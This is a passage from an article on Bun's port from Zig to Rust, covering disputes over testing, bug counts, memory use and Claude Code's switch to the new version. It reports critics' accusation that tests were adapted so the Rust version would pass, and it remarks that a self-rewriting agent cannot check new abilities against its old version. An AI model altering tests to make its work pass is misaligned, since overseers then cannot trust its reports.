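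Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had already been testing the Zig version with large numbers of random inputs, and says the team had told him otherwise. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report, says critics accused the developers of adapting some tests so that the Rust version would pass. The accusation could be true even if nobody skipped or deleted a test.

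The new version fixed 128 known bugs, according to Sumner. When the old version built the same project 2,000 times, its memory use grew to 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 for the new one. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and he says it started 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise.

The port was unusually easy to test because the new program was supposed to do the same things as the old one. People had spent years writing tests of that behaviour, and the old program could supply the right answer wherever a test was missing. An agent that rewrites itself to become more capable can't check its new abilities against its old version, which couldn't do those tasks.
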